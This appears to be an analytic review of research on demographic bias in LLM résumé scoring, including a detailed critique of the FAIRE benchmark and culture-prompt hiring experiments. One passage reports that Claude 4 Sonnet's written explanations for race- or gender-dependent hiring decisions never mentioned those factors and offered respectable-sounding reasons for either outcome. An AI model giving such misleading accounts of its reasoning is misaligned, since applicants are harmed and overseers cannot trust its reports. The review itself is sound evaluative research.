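Human graders sometimes lack evidence because they don't look for it. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, told evaluators how different groups had performed and let them obtain individuals' results before judging them. The evaluators gathered too little individual information, so they overlooked talented candidates from the lower-performing groups. A model that scores a single document can't gather more evidence, but a larger system around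 it can. Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, describe a hiring assistant that asks applicants for missing details before it scores them, which should raise $r$.

### Associations in models that pass bias tests

The missing-evidence account holds only if models have learned different expectations for different groups. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, looked for stereotyped associations in models that seem unbiased when asked directly. On a benchmark of ambiguous questions designed to draw out stereotypes, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information 98% of the time. They then adapted the implicit association test for eight models. Each model was given a list of words and asked to write one of two names or labels beside each, for example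 "Julia" or "Ben" beside "wedding" and "office". The eight models on average showed stereotyped associations on 19 of 21 topics. In one response, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones.

In a second test, the models assigned people to roles. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a White candidate for an executive one. These decisions were less biased than the word pairings. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also linked the pairings to the decisions. A one-point rise in GPT-4's association score went with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairings could have influenced the decision that followed.

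*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same split between direct and indirect tests in later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. But it is unclear how much of this applies to résumés, because "black" and "white" are also colours. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on similar word pairings, where an unbiased model would link "black" with the negative item half the time. The model did so 64.1% of the time before post-training and 91.4% afterwards. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the post-trained model's figure fell to 38.5%, a bias in the other direction. Sun and colleagues also examined the internal activity of a smaller Llama 3 model and concluded that post-trained models process the ambiguous words as colours, so their training against racism doesn't take effect. Résumés usually have names on them, so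 the 38.5% figure is probably more relevant.

Reasoning before answering also weakens the associations in some models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, with positive scores indicating stereotyped pairings. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 without reasoning and 0.18 with it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.41 and o3, a separate reasoning model, averaged 0.13. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Developers increasingly turn reasoning on by default, so the older scores may overstate the associations in some current systems.

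A model's outputs can also look even-handed when its internal activity differs between demographic groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity related to expertise and shows that strengthening or weakening it changes how often a model recommends hiring. The internal signals that affected hiring differed between demographic groups even where the hiring decisions didn't clearly differ. Such a difference might affect scores when a document contains little other evidence, but this is speculation because the finding concerns hiring decisions, not scores on vague and precise criteria.

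### Permission to use personal details

A criterion also affects which details count. Membership of a rowing club has no bearing on whether an applicant knows Python, but it could affect a judgement about whether they would fit in. If a score is a weighted sum of details $x_j$, the gap between two versions of a résumé is

$$\sum_j w_j\,(x_j^g - x_j^h)$$

Hobbies, languages and memberships often reveal which group someone belongs to. A vague criterion lets a model count them toward the score, whereas a precise one should give them no weight.

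This mechanism doesn't require any belief about the group. A model could have identical expectations of Black and White applicants and still give higher marks to rowers. Tests can distinguish this from a model filling in missing evidence with learned expectations. In that case, changing the name should be enough to produce a gap, and adding a paragraph about the applicant's teamwork should shrink it. If the criterion merely lets hobbies count, deleting the hobbies should remove the gap, but changing the name should have no effect, so paired tests that change only the name would miss the problem.

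Precise criteria may not exclude irrelevant details as well as the permission account assumes. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated technical understanding from interviews. It found at least basic understanding in 7 of 11 interviews with confident answers, but in only 2 of 11 with hedged ones. With so few interviews, a difference of that size would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If the effect is real, how someone speaks can affect a score for what they know, and vague and precise criteria would differ less than the permission account suggests.

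### An unstated reference point

Scoring cultural fit means comparing an applicant with a company's culture. If the prompt doesn't describe that culture, and the *FAIRE* rubric doesn't, the model has to fill one in, perhaps from the job title and the advert. It might use a stereotype of who normally does the job. If so, the score gap between demographic groups should change direction between jobs. A man might lose points for fit on a nursing team and gain them on a building site, so the average gap across many occupations could be close to zero even if the gaps in individual jobs were large.

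Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how the wording of job adverts affects the scores of candidates whose profiles differ only in stated race. They wrote twenty pairs of adverts, with the same job title in each pair. One version promised a structured, bias-aware evaluation, while the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "mirror our long-standing enterprise culture". Six open models then rated how strongly they would recommend the job to each candidate, from 1 to 10. The cultural-fit wording substantially lowered the scores of non-White candidates.

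The profiles were otherwise identical, so hobbies can't explain the result. The models may have assumed that "our long-standing culture" meant a mostly White workplace, which would produce this result. But an advert that stresses tradition and sameness may also be a sign that the employer prefers the majority, and the models may have acted on that sign. The models were also very small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the study varied the whole advert rather than one criterion in a rubric.

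Wang and colleagues, however, found that the penalty for disability was larger in occupations where more workers are disabled. If models compared applicants with a typical worker, disabled candidates should do better in those occupations. This isn't a direct test either, because the models were making hiring decisions, not judging fit.

Employers could avoid this problem by describing their culture to the model. Filatova and colleagues' system compares each applicant with the company's stated values, but they evaluated it for speed and agreement with recruiters, not for bias. A description could also introduce its own bias. For example, if a firm tells the model that its staff like to relax at the golf club, the model could favor applicants from demographic groups that are more likely to play golf.

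### The halo effect

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike documented the halo effect in human ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the halo effect as a reason to have models judge one criterion at a time.

Suppose halo moves the gap on every criterion halfway towards the average. In the earlier example, the gap on the skills criteria would rise from 0.05 to 0.08 and the gap on fit would fall from 0.35 to 0.23, but the gap in the total would still be 0.11. With a complete halo, every criterion would have a gap of 0.11. A researcher comparing the criteria would then find no amplification, even though cultural fit produced almost two thirds of the total gap.

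Some halo effect is plausible because a model that returns all its scores in one response produces them in sequence, and each score can depend on the ones before it.

*LLM Judges as Raters* tests for halo in twelve models that graded student essays on several criteria. It measures halo as the correlation that remains between the scores after a statistical model accounts for essay quality and grader severity. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. When models and humans graded the same essays on the same criteria, no model had more halo than the worse of the two human raters. An initial comparison with trained humans had suggested that models might have more halo, but the models and humans in it graded different essays on different criteria. Scoring each criterion in a separate request cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in six of the cheaper models.

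Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, exploited this tendency by editing stories so that a model would overrate them if it let its score on one criterion affect the others. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, scores rose by at least half a point for 34% of stories with the edits and 8% without them. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 19% and 4%. The effect was generally weaker in a role-playing task, which they attributed to its rubric scoring each criterion independently. Chen and colleagues draw on this work in their survey to argue that every added criterion gives criteria more ways to interfere with one another. A longer rubric may therefore make it harder to keep a vague criterion from affecting the other scores.

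A halo effect can also start from appearance. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested how models that accept images choose between opposite traits, such as trustworthy and untrustworthy. Making a face more attractive significantly changed the models' choices for 92.6% of the trait pairs on average, almost always towards the positive trait. This matters for systems that score video interviews. The evidence for written résumés is indirect, because the studies of halo effects between criteria used essays, stories and role-play.

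### Bunched scores and adjusted standards

A vague criterion could also produce a smaller gap between groups than a precise one. A model with no definition to apply may have no particular reason to deduct marks, so it may give nearly everyone a high score. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models acted as hiring managers and read completed questionnaires. None rejected anyone, and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat rated every candidate "Strongly Recommend".

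Rounding can also hide a gap. Suppose a model scores in whole points, and its underlying judgements of two versions of a résumé are 4.9 and 4.55. Both round to 5, and the 0.35 difference disappears. If the judgements are 4.7 and 4.35, they round to 5 and 4, and the gap grows to a full point. Rounding near the top would hide the gap for most applicants and exaggerate it for a few. A finer scale or a ranking should reveal the gap.

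Models might also adjust their standards by group, as people do when they call a woman "tall" relative to other women. Filatova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffmann and colleagues in which a model sometimes judged the same attributes by different rules for applicants with different demographic profiles. If models shift standards as people do, gaps between groups should follow stereotypes more closely when the model compares applicants directly than when it describes them one at a time.

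Bai and colleagues found GPT-4 less biased when it judged one person than when it divided two roles between two people. When asked only about female students, it was nearly as favourable about their studying science as about their studying the humanities. But when a model has to give each of two people a different role, even a slight preference decides who gets which. GPT-4 could therefore have behaved this way without shifting its standards.

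### Training that overcorrects

Developers train models not to discriminate, and this training might push scores too far the other way. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Prasanna Tambe and colleagues audited eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and found that women and people of colour received slightly higher ratings than White men with the same qualifications. The pattern held when the researchers changed the prompts or removed the interview transcripts. They suggest overcorrection in post-training as a possible cause.

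Wang and colleagues have better evidence that post-training is responsible, because they compared models before and after it. Overall, the post-trained models were 13% more likely to select women than otherwise identical men, and 8% more likely to select Black candidates than otherwise identical White ones. In the ten matched comparisons, post-training increased these two advantages by 396% and 413%, making each about five times as large. Some of this growth is less striking because the models barely responded to qualifications before post-training either, and their responses to qualifications grew by 235% to 352%.

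Disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be selected than others, and post-training made this penalty worse, which should not have happened if the training simply favoured every disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues point to the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family they tested whose data is fully open. In its safety examples, content advocating equality for disabled people was 34% rarer than the equivalent for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the overcorrection hypothesis but supports it only weakly, because there are only three groups to compare.

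The effect of overcorrection on a vague criterion may depend on how post-training changes the scores. If it changes the expectation for a group, the weighted average still applies with the sign reversed, and cultural fit still has the larger gap. If it instead adds a fixed bonus to each of the group's scores, the gaps can end up equal in size but opposite in direction. For example, a group with a penalty of 0.05 on skills and 0.35 on fit that receives a bonus of 0.2 on both would have an advantage of 0.15 on skills and a penalty of 0.15 on fit. The test for amplification would then find nothing, although the two criteria favour different groups.

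Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the bonus might also depend on how obvious the demographic cue is. Post-training may lead a model to favour Black applicants when a name clearly signals race, but leave an old stereotype in place when only a club or a neighbourhood hints at it. Nobody has established this for résumé scores, but it would be easy to test by varying the cue.

### What each mechanism predicts

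More than one mechanism can operate at once, so researchers can seldom tell what caused a score gap from its size. They can learn more by changing the résumé, the prompt or the model and checking whether the gap changes.

| Mechanism | Gap on a vague criterion, compared with a precise one | Group it favours | Change that should reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Larger | The group with the higher learned expectation | More evidence about the trait shrinks the gap |
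| Permission | Larger | The group whose hobbies, languages or memberships score well | Deleting those details removes the gap, even if the name stays |
| Unstated reference point | Larger within a job, but may average out across jobs | The group that resembles the imagined employee | Describing the company's culture changes the gap |
| Halo effect | Similar, because the gap spreads to every criterion | The same group on every criterion | Scoring criteria in separate requests restores the contrast |
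| Bunched scores | Smaller for most applicants | Often neither | A finer scale or a ranking exposes a gap |
| Standards adjusted by group | Smaller or reversed | Possibly the group with the lower expectation | Ranking applicants together brings back the stereotyped gap |
| Overcorrection | Larger, smaller or reversed | Groups that the training protects most | The gap differs before and after post-training |

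## The FAIRE test of cultural fit against skill relevance

FAIRE, a benchmark that Wen and colleagues released in April 2025, provides the most direct published comparison of bias on cultural fit and on skills. They scored résumés with five models on five criteria and found that the largest racial gap was always bigger on cultural fit than on skill relevance, usually by a factor of two. We would expect this pattern if subjective criteria amplify bias. But the study omits much of the information needed to check the comparison, and some results in its appendix are hard to reconcile with a simple effect of race.

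### The résumés and the rubric

Wen and colleagues took real résumés from a public dataset, in ten occupational categories that included teaching, finance, agriculture and cooking. They added racial cues either by attaching a name such as Ryan Wang or Eniola Yeboah to the original text (a name edit) or by changing the description of the applicant's work (an experience edit). For example, one applicant had supported "students in STEM fields", and the edited versions said Black, Asian, Hispanic, Native American or White students. The researchers made similar edits for gender.

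Each model received a job description, a résumé and the rubric, and scored the applicant from 1 to 5 on five criteria: relevance to the role, significance of experience, skill relevance, past achievements, and cultural fit combined with personal traits. For the last criterion, the model judged how well the candidate's "background and personal traits fit within the company culture", but the prompt doesn't describe that culture.

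The rubric describes every score on every criterion, and its descriptions for skills are not much more precise than those for fit. On skill relevance, the descriptions of levels 2 and 3 both begin with "some relevant skills", and level 5 is a "perfect match". The two criteria therefore differ in subject at least as much as in vagueness. The word "background" in the fit criterion is also close to an instruction to consider where an applicant comes from, and the skills criterion contains nothing similar. To test the effect of vagueness alone, an experimenter would have to keep the subject fixed and compare an undefined "cultural fit" with a defined one.

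The FAIRE test seems to have used few résumés. In eight of the ten occupations, every average in the racial results is a multiple of 0.02, as ten résumés with five whole-number scores each would produce. The averages for finance and engineering are consistent with nine and eight résumés, respectively. That would make 97 résumés in all, each in several versions.

### The largest gaps

For each model, Wen and colleagues report one racial gap on each of three criteria and name the group it applies to. A positive gap means the edited résumés scored higher than the unedited ones.

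| Model | Cultural fit | Significance/impact | Skill relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.80 (Asian) | +0.60 (Asian) | +0.40 (Asian) |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.10 (Hispanic) | −0.04 (Asian) | −0.05 (Native American) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.20 (Hispanic) | +0.14 (Black) | +0.10 (White) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.20 (Asian) | −0.18 (Asian) | −0.10 (Black) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.50 (Asian) | −0.40 (Asian) | −0.30 (Black) |

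The average absolute gap is 0.36 on cultural fit, 0.27 on significance and 0.19 on skill relevance. GPT-4o accounts for almost half of the cultural fit figure, but the order is the same without it, with averages of 0.25, 0.19 and 0.14.

All five models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Even these five did not share a stereotype. GPT-4o raised the scores of Asian résumés on every criterion in the table, while Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered them on fit and significance.

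The groups also change from column to column, which complicates the test for amplification because it compares the same groups on both criteria. Still, each model had at least one racial group whose score moved more on cultural fit than on skill relevance, at least in raw points. Llama's largest gap on skill relevance was 0.30, for Black résumés, so its gap for Asian résumés on that criterion was at most 0.30. Its gap for Asian résumés on cultural fit was 0.50. The same reasoning applies to the other models.

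### How much could be noise

Wen and colleagues report the gaps only in raw points. They don't report how widely scores varied on each criterion, so readers can't put the gaps on a common scale. In four of the five models, the gap on fit is exactly twice the gap on skills. If fit scores in those models were also twice as spread out as skill scores, the standardized gaps would be equal.

GPT-4o's results are also harder to interpret because scores are capped at 5. The unedited résumés averaged about 4.1 across all criteria. If they averaged 4.6 on skill relevance, the Asian versions could gain at most 0.4 on it. Cultural fit must have started at 4.2 or lower, since it rose by 0.80. The cap might therefore explain why GPT-4o's gap on skill relevance was only half its gap on cultural fit. It can't explain the results for Llama and Sonnet, whose scores went down.

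Choosing the largest of five racial gaps makes this problem worse. When an edit has no effect, the largest of five independent gaps averages about 1.6 standard errors, twice the average for one group chosen in advance. Suppose that race has no effect, and that random variation between two scores of the same résumé has a standard deviation of 0.6 on cultural fit and 0.3 on skill relevance. With 97 résumés, the largest gaps would average about 0.10 and 0.05, which match GPT-4o-mini's results. The averages would be slightly lower if we accounted for the baseline that all five gaps share.

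Noise on that scale couldn't produce GPT-4o's gap of 0.80. But the study has no repeat runs to measure the noise, and it doesn't give error estimates for individual criteria. Its significance tests use overall scores, averaged over the criteria, with each of the ten occupations as one observation. These tests can show that an edit changed the overall score, but not whether it changed cultural fit more than skill relevance.

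### Name edits and experience edits

The appendix lists overall scores for every occupation, racial group and type of edit. The averages below are calculated from those scores, with equal weight for each occupation, and show the change from the unedited résumé.

| Model | Asian, experience edit | White, experience edit | Asian, name edit | White, name edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.37 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
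| GPT-4o-mini | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.04 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.36 | −0.01 |

GPT-4o's preference for Asian résumés came almost entirely from the experience edits. These raised the overall score in every occupation, by 0.20 in finance and 0.60 in agriculture, and the average gain is more than eight standard errors from zero. Using an Asian name instead raised the score by only 0.04, the smallest gain of the five racial groups. A general bias in favor of Asian applicants should have appeared with the name alone.

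The appendix also lets a reader compare racial groups with each other instead of with the unedited résumé, and this changes the results for Llama. Experience edits lowered its scores for White résumés by as much as for Asian ones, leaving essentially no gap between the two groups. Name edits produced a large gap, because Asian names lowered scores by 0.36 points and White names barely lowered them. For GPT-4o, the gap between Black and White résumés, which much of the research on hiring discrimination concerns, was less than 0.02 with either type of edit.

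Llama's pattern is also odd because two quite different changes, adding a name and rewriting a job, sometimes lowered scores by nearly the same amounts in the same occupations. Asian experience edits lowered scores by 0.72 in sales, 0.77 in engineering and 0.04 in IT. Asian names lowered them by 0.74, 0.77 and 0.04, and White experience edits by 0.90, 0.80 and 0.04. By contrast, scores with White and Hispanic names stayed within 0.05 of the baseline in every occupation, and Native American experience edits never changed a score by more than 0.08.

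This pattern looks more like two batches of scores produced under different conditions, perhaps with a different model version or setting, than a response to race. That is a guess, and Wen and colleagues don't comment on the pattern. But Llama's baseline also changes where race can't be the reason, since the unedited sales résumés average 4.28 beside the racial edits and 4.66 beside one of the sets of gender edits. If a change of conditions did cause the drops, we can learn little about cultural fit or skills from Llama's gaps of 0.50 and 0.30.

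Other figures in the paper don't match either:

- The main results give Llama an average of 4.76 for unedited résumés, but its occupation scores average about 4.55.
- They also show Native American résumés 0.26 below Llama's baseline. In the appendix, these résumés lost about 0.25 with name edits but gained 0.01 with experience edits.
- The baseline printed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet beside the experience edits is Claude 3.5 Haiku's, identical in all ten occupations.
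- With gender name edits, GPT-4o-mini's scores are identical to GPT-4o's, for both men and women. Its apparent penalty of almost 0.2 points for both is the result of subtracting one model's baseline from another model's scores.

The Sonnet error affects a conclusion about race. Wen and colleagues found that experience edits significantly lowered Sonnet's scores for all five racial groups, by 0.09 to 0.12. Against the separate baseline reported beside Sonnet's name edits, which the table above uses, the reductions are only 0.03 to 0.05, and none is significant at the 5% level in the same test. The paper doesn't give the scores behind Sonnet's gaps on cultural fit and skills, so it is unclear whether the error affected those too.

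The FAIRE paper also doesn't specify which edits those gaps cover, but GPT-4o's figures probably come from experience edits alone. If the overall score is a plain average of the five criteria, a gain of 0.37 means that the five gains add up to about 1.85. The three in the published table add up to 1.80, so the other two criteria, relevance to the role and past achievements, would have gained about 0.02 each. Including the name edits would make the overall gain smaller, and those two criteria would have had to fall sharply.

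If the published gaps are right, they would count against the claim that gaps grow with subjectivity. Skill relevance, supposedly the objective criterion, would have risen by 0.40 while two other criteria barely moved. But judging whether an applicant's achievements are "significant" or "outstanding" surely takes at least as much discretion as matching their skills to an advert. In that case, something other than vagueness must also have affected which criteria moved.

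### What the inserted word changes

The experience edits may have changed more than the applicant's apparent race. A person who helps Asian students in STEM need not be Asian. The phrase describes whom the applicant served, which an employer could reasonably consider when judging fit with the company's values. Supporting Black or Hispanic students may read as outreach to a group with fewer opportunities, while supporting White students may read as deliberately leaving others out. The technology the applicant used is the same in every version, so there is less reason for a skills score to change.

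A larger change on cultural fit could therefore come from the meaning of the new sentence, without any assumption about who wrote it. This effect would still matter, since applicants who do community work often do it within their own community. But it would differ from marking someone down for their race, and an employer would need a different remedy, since hiding names would not remove it.

Newer models also respond more strongly to explicit references to a group than to names. Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified applicants and allowed them to decline to choose. Models generally declined less often when an award or a professional association indicated race and gender than when only the names differed. With these explicit signals, they wrongly preferred a White man in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. This somewhat supports the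 idea that FAIRE's two kinds of edit measure different things. The awards are a cleaner signal than the rewritten experience because they describe the applicant, though a model could also treat an award as an achievement.

The comparison with unedited résumés is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o's scores rose on average with names from all five groups, including White names. Part of the increase may be a response to having any name at all, or the unedited résumés may have scored low by chance.

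In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to résumés written for jobs in Singapore, then had 18 models choose between each expanded résumé and the same résumé without these additions. The models' average win rates for the expanded résumés were about 10 percentage points away from an even split, while the best- and worst-treated of the eight demographic groups differed by only 6.5 points on average. A researcher who compared only the expanded and shorter résumés would have mistaken a response to extra material for a response to ethnicity or gender. Tan and colleagues also concede that the material can be relevant to a job, since membership of a robotics club may suggest technical interest.

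FAIRE has no comparable control, but one would be easy to add by inserting a word that doesn't refer to race. If "first-year students" moved the cultural-fit score as much as "Asian students" did, the gap would have little to do with race.

### Small gaps and contradictory rankings

Except with Llama, changing the name shifted scores by an average of about 0.1 points or less. Larger gains and losses for individual applicants may have cancelled out. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found something similar in the summaries that models write about applicants. They had four models, including GPT-4o-mini, write nearly a million summaries of résumés that differed only in the name. In each summary, three sentences had to report facts from the résumé, and a fourth had to explain how the applicant's experience suited the job. Each model summarised every version twice,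 which showed how much the text varied when the name stayed the same.

Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than rerunning the model did, especially in the later sentences. The average sentiment of the summaries differed between groups by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual content stayed largely stable, but the evaluative language varied more, mostly in a few extreme cases. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences made the decisions less stable without consistently favouring any group.

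This finding parallels the claim about cultural fit, because the models had more freedom in the evaluative sentence than in the factual ones. But it concerns what models write, not how they score a criterion. The finding also suggests that FAIRE's averages could miss the most important cases. Nghiem and colleagues compared the versions of each résumé individually, and the cultural-fit scores could be compared the same way.

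A model can also have small gaps because it barely distinguishes between candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025), an audit of eight AI platforms, describes systems that look neutral because they can't tell candidates apart. GPT-4o-mini has some of the smallest racial gaps in FAIRE, and its average score for unedited résumés ranged only from 4.32 to 4.48 across occupations. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, the same model picked the better of two résumés in just 50% to 59% of the pairs that differed by one qualification, and it usually declined to choose in the rest. Llama 3.3 70B did even worse, at 44% to 50%, but has large gaps in FAIRE, so insensitivity to qualifications doesn't guarantee even scores.

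However, when a résumé states the softer qualities that a cultural-fit criterion covers, models use them almost as reliably as educational credentials. The models that Castleman and colleagues tested picked the better of two résumés 81% of the time on average when the résumés differed in something like passion or curiosity, and 85% of the time when they differed in an educational credential. FAIRE doesn't show how often its résumés mentioned such softer qualities, and it would be useful to know whether the gap on cultural fit was smaller when they did.

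Wen and colleagues also had the models rank five résumés at a time, one for each racial group, and the results often conflict with the scores. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored the groups fairly evenly, gave Black résumés an average rank of 1.7 and Native American ones 4.3, where 1 is best. Llama, which had given Asian résumés lower scores, gave them the best average rank, 2.6. GPT-4o favored Asian résumés when scoring but ranked Black ones slightly ahead.

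The ranking task made race much more explicit. The prompt stated that each résumé had a race label and asked for an ordered list of races. The five résumés also came from different originals, so their quality could differ. Because the rankings cover only overall strength, they can't show whether cultural fit widened a gap. They do show that a model's apparent preference can reverse with the task, even within one study.

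The gender results don't help compare the criteria, because Wen and colleagues report them only as overall scores and rankings. The paper seems to have only one version, dated 2 April 2025, and no published replication or critique. Its code and data are public, so rerunning the test on current models would be cheap. A rerun would need to report every group's score on all five criteria, with repeated runs and a neutral insertion as a control.

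## Experiments that add company culture to the hiring prompt

The FAIRE prompt asked models to judge cultural fit without describing the culture. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instead gave models a long description of a real company's culture and asked only whether to interview the applicant. Models that had treated Black and White applicants almost equally then began to favour Black applicants. A 2026 preprint reported almost no effect in a similar experiment on newer models.

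### The Meta prompt

Karvonen and Marks started with 120 real résumés from people in information technology and dropped nine very long ones in most runs. They made four versions of each résumé, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. In the prompt, they told the model it was a candidate screening agent and asked for "Yes" or "No".

Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias:

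- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning about legal consequences, which forbade discrimination both against historically disadvantaged groups and in their favour
- advice to look for hidden assumptions, such as an unnecessary requirement that might exclude some groups
- a long statement of principles, which warned against "replacing one kind of bias with another"

They tested the four instructions separately and averaged the results.

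In the more realistic setting, the prompt added that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT roles in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle. It told the model to keep the company's culture and values in mind and gave several hundred words from Meta's careers page, with headings such as "Move fast" and "Build awesome things". The added text listed no required skills. In some runs, the model also had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. In others, it had to both write this reasoning and accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%.

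The table shows how many percentage points more often each model accepted the Black versions than the White ones, with the overall acceptance rate in brackets. The figures are averages calculated from Karvonen and Marks's raw results. The Claude column covers Claude 4 Sonnet in the first two rows and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the last two.

| Setting | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
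| No company text | 1.1 (84%) | 0.5 (80%) | 1.1 (75%) |
| Meta text | 8.9 (68%) | 8.4 (49%) | 6.6 (59%) |
| Meta text, written reasoning | 2.4 (84%) | 0.1 (87%) | 3.8 (80%) |
| Meta text, written reasoning, top-10% limit | 7.8 (62%) | 7.3 (47%) | 4.6 (20%) |

Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), had the largest average gap. The gap rose from 2 points to nearly 12 with the Meta text, and reached 15 with one of the four instructions.

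The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. For gender, though, a gap sometimes appeared even with the simple prompts. GPT-4o accepted women 3.8 points more often without any company text, and adding the Meta text raised the gap to 6.1 points.

These gaps are less precise than the published error bars suggest. Karvonen and Marks calculated the error bars as if the four instructions gave independent results, but all four runs used the same résumés. If the answer differed within 15% of the pairs, a single run would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the average of four runs would have a standard error between 1.25 and 2.5 points. The gaps of 7 to 9 points would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the gap of 2.4 points could easily be due to it.

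### Culture or a higher bar

Adding company culture text to the prompt made the models much stricter. Gemini accepted 80% of applicants without the text and 49% with it. A stricter model can show a larger gap between demographic groups even if its preference stays the same, because more applicants are then close to the acceptance threshold. A larger gap is therefore not enough to show that the text's vagueness increases bias.

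The gaps track the acceptance rates quite closely, growing as the rates fall. All three Meta rows in the table include the culture text, but Gemini's gap almost disappeared when written reasoning raised its acceptance rate to 87%, and returned when the top-10% limit lowered the rate to 47%. The open-weight models show a similar pattern. With the Meta text, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%, with a gap of 11.6 points, and Gemma-3 12B's fell from 86% to 54%, with a gap of 10.3 points. Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 27B still accepted about 80% or more, and their gaps were 2.1 and 3.9 points.

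A stricter bar probably explains only part of the increase in the gap. Suppose that a model's judgements of applicants follow a bell curve and that it accepts everyone above some threshold. A preference that produces Claude's 1.1-point gap at an acceptance rate of 84% would then produce a gap of about 1.7 points at 68%. The actual gap was 8.9 points, which suggests that the Meta text made the preference itself about five times as large. This estimate depends on the bell curve, and a small preference could matter more if the judgements bunch together instead.

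It is also unclear which part of the Meta text had this effect. No published run tests the company's name, the locations and the culture description separately, and none imposes the top-10% limit without company text. A useful control would be a passage of the same length about Meta's products or offices. If that produced the same gap, culture would explain little of it.

Even an effect clearly caused by the culture text would be only indirect evidence about subjective criteria. Karvonen and Marks never asked the models to score fit, so their results can't be used to compare demographic gaps in fit scores with gaps in skills scores. The text may have changed how the models judged fit, or how favorably they judged the whole résumé.

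### A preference that doesn't match the stereotype

Karvonen and Marks found that adding company culture to the prompt disadvantaged White men with every company they tried, including General Motors, Palantir and Meta. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models copied the prejudices of human interviewers, and it fits the idea that developers' training against discrimination overcorrects. Gao and colleagues found that models which favour White names also tend to favour male ones, so preferences for Black and for female applicants may also share a source.

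The culture text itself might also have caused the preference. Meta's careers page had a section on accessibility and engagement, in which an executive says the company needs "as many different voices as we can get". Karvonen and Marks deleted that section and ran the test again, and the gaps were about as large as before. This makes it unlikely that the diversity language was the main cause, but doesn't fully rule it out, because the remaining text still listed "Serve everyone" and "Promote economic opportunity" among Meta's principles.

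The anti-bias instructions could have contributed too, since they mention race and gender in every prompt. They can't be enough to cause the gap alone, because there was almost no racial gap when the same instructions were used without the company text. But Karvonen and Marks report no runs without an instruction, so it is unclear whether the instructions made the gap in the Meta setting smaller or larger. Telling the models not to favour disadvantaged groups clearly didn't prevent the gaps. With the long statement of principles, the racial gaps were 9.6 points for Claude, 11.3 for Gemini and 8.3 for GPT-4o. With the short legal reminder, they were 11.3, 6.2 and 1.3.

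The effect of written reasoning is also hard to interpret. It may have made the models attend to qualifications, or only made them more lenient, which leaves less room for a gap. For Claude, the comparison is also between different models. Tan and colleagues found that asking their 18 models for a rationale didn't reliably reduce bias and could increase it.

The reasoning also did not reveal the preference when there was one. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic details changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one example, an applicant with about twenty years in military and government IT got an interview as "Tamika Williams", with an explanation that called the skills "transferable", but got a rejection as "Todd Baker" that cited the lack of "modern tech company experience". Rivera's hiring managers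 also interpreted the same hobbies in opposite ways, although they were open about their reasons. One pair of explanations can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a model can easily produce a respectable reason for either decision.

Removing names doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line about membership of an alumni technology network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). With the Meta text, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each accepted applicants from the historically Black colleges 7.6 percentage points more often. The colleges may differ in prestige or in other ways, so race isn't the only possible explanation.

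### Correcting the model from the inside

With the four open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the computation itself. As a model reads, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. They compared the average activations for text about Black and White people, and used the difference to define a direction $u$ (of length 1) that tracks race. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation $v$ with

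$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

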